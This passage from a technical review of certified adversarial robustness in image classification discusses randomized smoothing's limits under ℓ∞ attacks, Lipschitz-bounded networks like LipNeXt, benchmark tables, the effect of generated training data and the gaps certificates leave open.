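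Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. For the guarantee to hold whatever the base classifier, the noise distribution must stay almost the same when an attacker shifts it by any allowed perturbation. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by at least ε√(d/2) in each of at least d/2 perpendicular directions, so the noise must be spread widely in all of them. They proved that the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixel values must therefore grow in proportion to d, and concluded that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

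These theorems limit certificates that use only the votes and must hold for every possible base classifier, so they do not show that robust classifiers are impossible. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. For images enlarged by copying pixels, σ can grow with the image's width, so the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink.

Current networks are far from tolerating the noise required. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the clean accuracy of a smoothed ImageNet network from 74.4% to 56.0%. The usual ℓ∞ budget requires a σ much larger than 1.0.

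Some researchers have tried to reduce the dimension. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly varies. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths two smaller versions of each image. Neither method has replaced the simple conversion, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes as the state of the art for ℓ∞ certificates.

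### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network can also come with certificates by design. If its scores never change faster than L times the change in the image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can change its answer. The √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the highest score and raises the second at the same time.

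Every network built from standard layers other than attention layers has a finite L, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and simple estimates are far too high to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks whose L is known in advance. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if no layer increases the distance between two inputs, L is at most 1 for the whole network. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

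The network must also learn to separate its scores widely, or its certified radii will be correct but close to zero. However, a wide separation is little evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary and a Lipschitz-bounded network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top score leads by 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 removes that lead. The bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24.

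These certificates take a single run of the network and hold with certainty, whereas a smoothing certificate takes thousands of runs and has a small chance of being wrong. However, they restrict how the network can be designed. Standard attention layers, which are central to the transformers with the highest recorded accuracy under attack, have no finite L, and nobody has certified a transformer this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipNeXt* avoids both attention and convolution by shifting parts of its internal features sideways between orthogonal matrices, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights.

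### The best certified accuracies

Where the budgets match, the table compares certified accuracies with the attack-tested records from earlier sections. The smoothing figures come from Sun and colleagues' experiments. The Lipschitz figures come from LipNeXt, except the ℓ∞ one, which *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports for a network called SortNet.

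| Dataset and budget | Certified by smoothing | Certified by a Lipschitz bound | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 (0.14) | – | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 (0.42) | – | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 57.0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8.8% | 41.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 (0.14) | – | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | 64.4% | – | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 52.4% | 22.4% | – |
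| ImageNet, ℓ2 2.0 | 25.2% | – | 70.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0% | – | 71.0% |

For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, smoothing gives far stronger guarantees than other methods, and its results have improved a lot. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Much of the later progress comes from better components. The network that reached 64.4% and 52.4% uses a diffusion model with 552 million weights to remove the noise and a transformer with 305 million to classify the result. The smoothing figures for ImageNet are all multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 test images, so their 95% margins of error are probably about four points.

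The ℓ∞ rows show the dimension barrier. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best network in Sun and colleagues' main comparison certifies only 8.8% of images at 1.75. SortNet, which limits its sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm directly, certifies 41.8%, so it works better at this budget than converting ℓ2 certificates. On ImageNet, 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With a σ of 1.0 and the 10,000 noisy copies that Sun and colleagues use, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2, so smoothing at these settings cannot certify any image at 4/255.

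Certified and attack-tested accuracy differ by 33 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by 45 points on ImageNet at an ℓ2 length of 2. The two accuracies in each comparison come from different networks, so the gaps may arise because certificates understate how robust a network is, because networks suitable for certification are less robust, or both.

The best σ for smoothing differs from image to image, and Sun and colleagues' method addresses this weakness too. A second smoothed network chooses σ for each image, with a certified radius within which the choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the classifier's. On ImageNet, the method certified more images at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 than the previous method of this kind, but fewer than fixing σ at 0.5.

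### Does more data raise certified accuracy?

Generated images raise certified accuracy as well as attack-tested accuracy. The table shows LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 for the same network of 256 million weights.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 (clean) | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| With generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
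| Gain in points | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

The gain in certified accuracy from generated images grows with the radius, as expected if robustness takes more data than accuracy. A network can raise its accuracy under attack merely by making attacks fail, but this cannot raise its certified accuracy. On ImageNet, generated images raised the certified accuracy of an earlier network, BRONet, from 37.6% to 40.7% at a radius of 36/255. SortNet gained only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

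Real photographs help too. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports training on subsets of CIFAR-10 with computation held constant. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255, while more computation on the same images helped much less. A competitive network trained on the original images reaches 62%. At five points per doubling, raising that to 90% would take about 50 times as many photographs. The true number is probably higher, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

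The networks in that study could also fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly with certificates at a radius of 1, but they did much worse on test images. The robust generalization gap therefore also appears in certified accuracy, which does not depend on the choice of attack.

It is unclear why generated images help here, as it is for adversarial training. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) found that more generated images improved certification but training on them alone made it worse. It suggests that generated images are easier to classify on average, so training on many of them can help a network learn a robust boundary instead of fitting hard examples. Results for SortNet suggest that generated images also prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% when it was trained only on the original images, but raised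 it slightly when generated images were added.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. LipNeXt's best ImageNet network at 36/255 misclassifies 43% of unmodified test images, and it certifies a wrong answer whenever the wrong class leads by enough. We can find these certified errors in a test set by checking the labels, but a new image has no label to check.

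An attacker may also change a new image before it reaches the network. If the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, and the attacker changed it by no more than ε, the original image would have got the same label. But a change of length ε can shorten the radius by up to ε, so the original image needs a radius of at least 2ε to guarantee that the received image still has a radius of ε. The smoothed ImageNet network, for example, has a certified accuracy of 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. If an attacker can change each image by up to 0.5, the network still labels at least 64.4% of images correctly, but only 52.4% are guaranteed to arrive with a radius large enough to prove that the attack did not change the label.

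The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the software that computes the certificates rounds. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the code for one Lipschitz method that found serious faults. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of them. A common way to estimate L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt is trained with low-precision arithmetic, which makes its bound depend on rounding throughout the process.

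Finally, the certified radius of a future image is unknown until the image arrives. Certified accuracy predicts the radius only on average, and only for images from the same source as the test images. In the contrast-and-brightness test, for example, changing the images made networks with certified defences easy to attack. Each changed image would need its own certificate, and wherever an attack could succeed, a correct certifier would return a radius smaller than the attack. A system that computes the radius for each image can decline to answer when the radius is too small.
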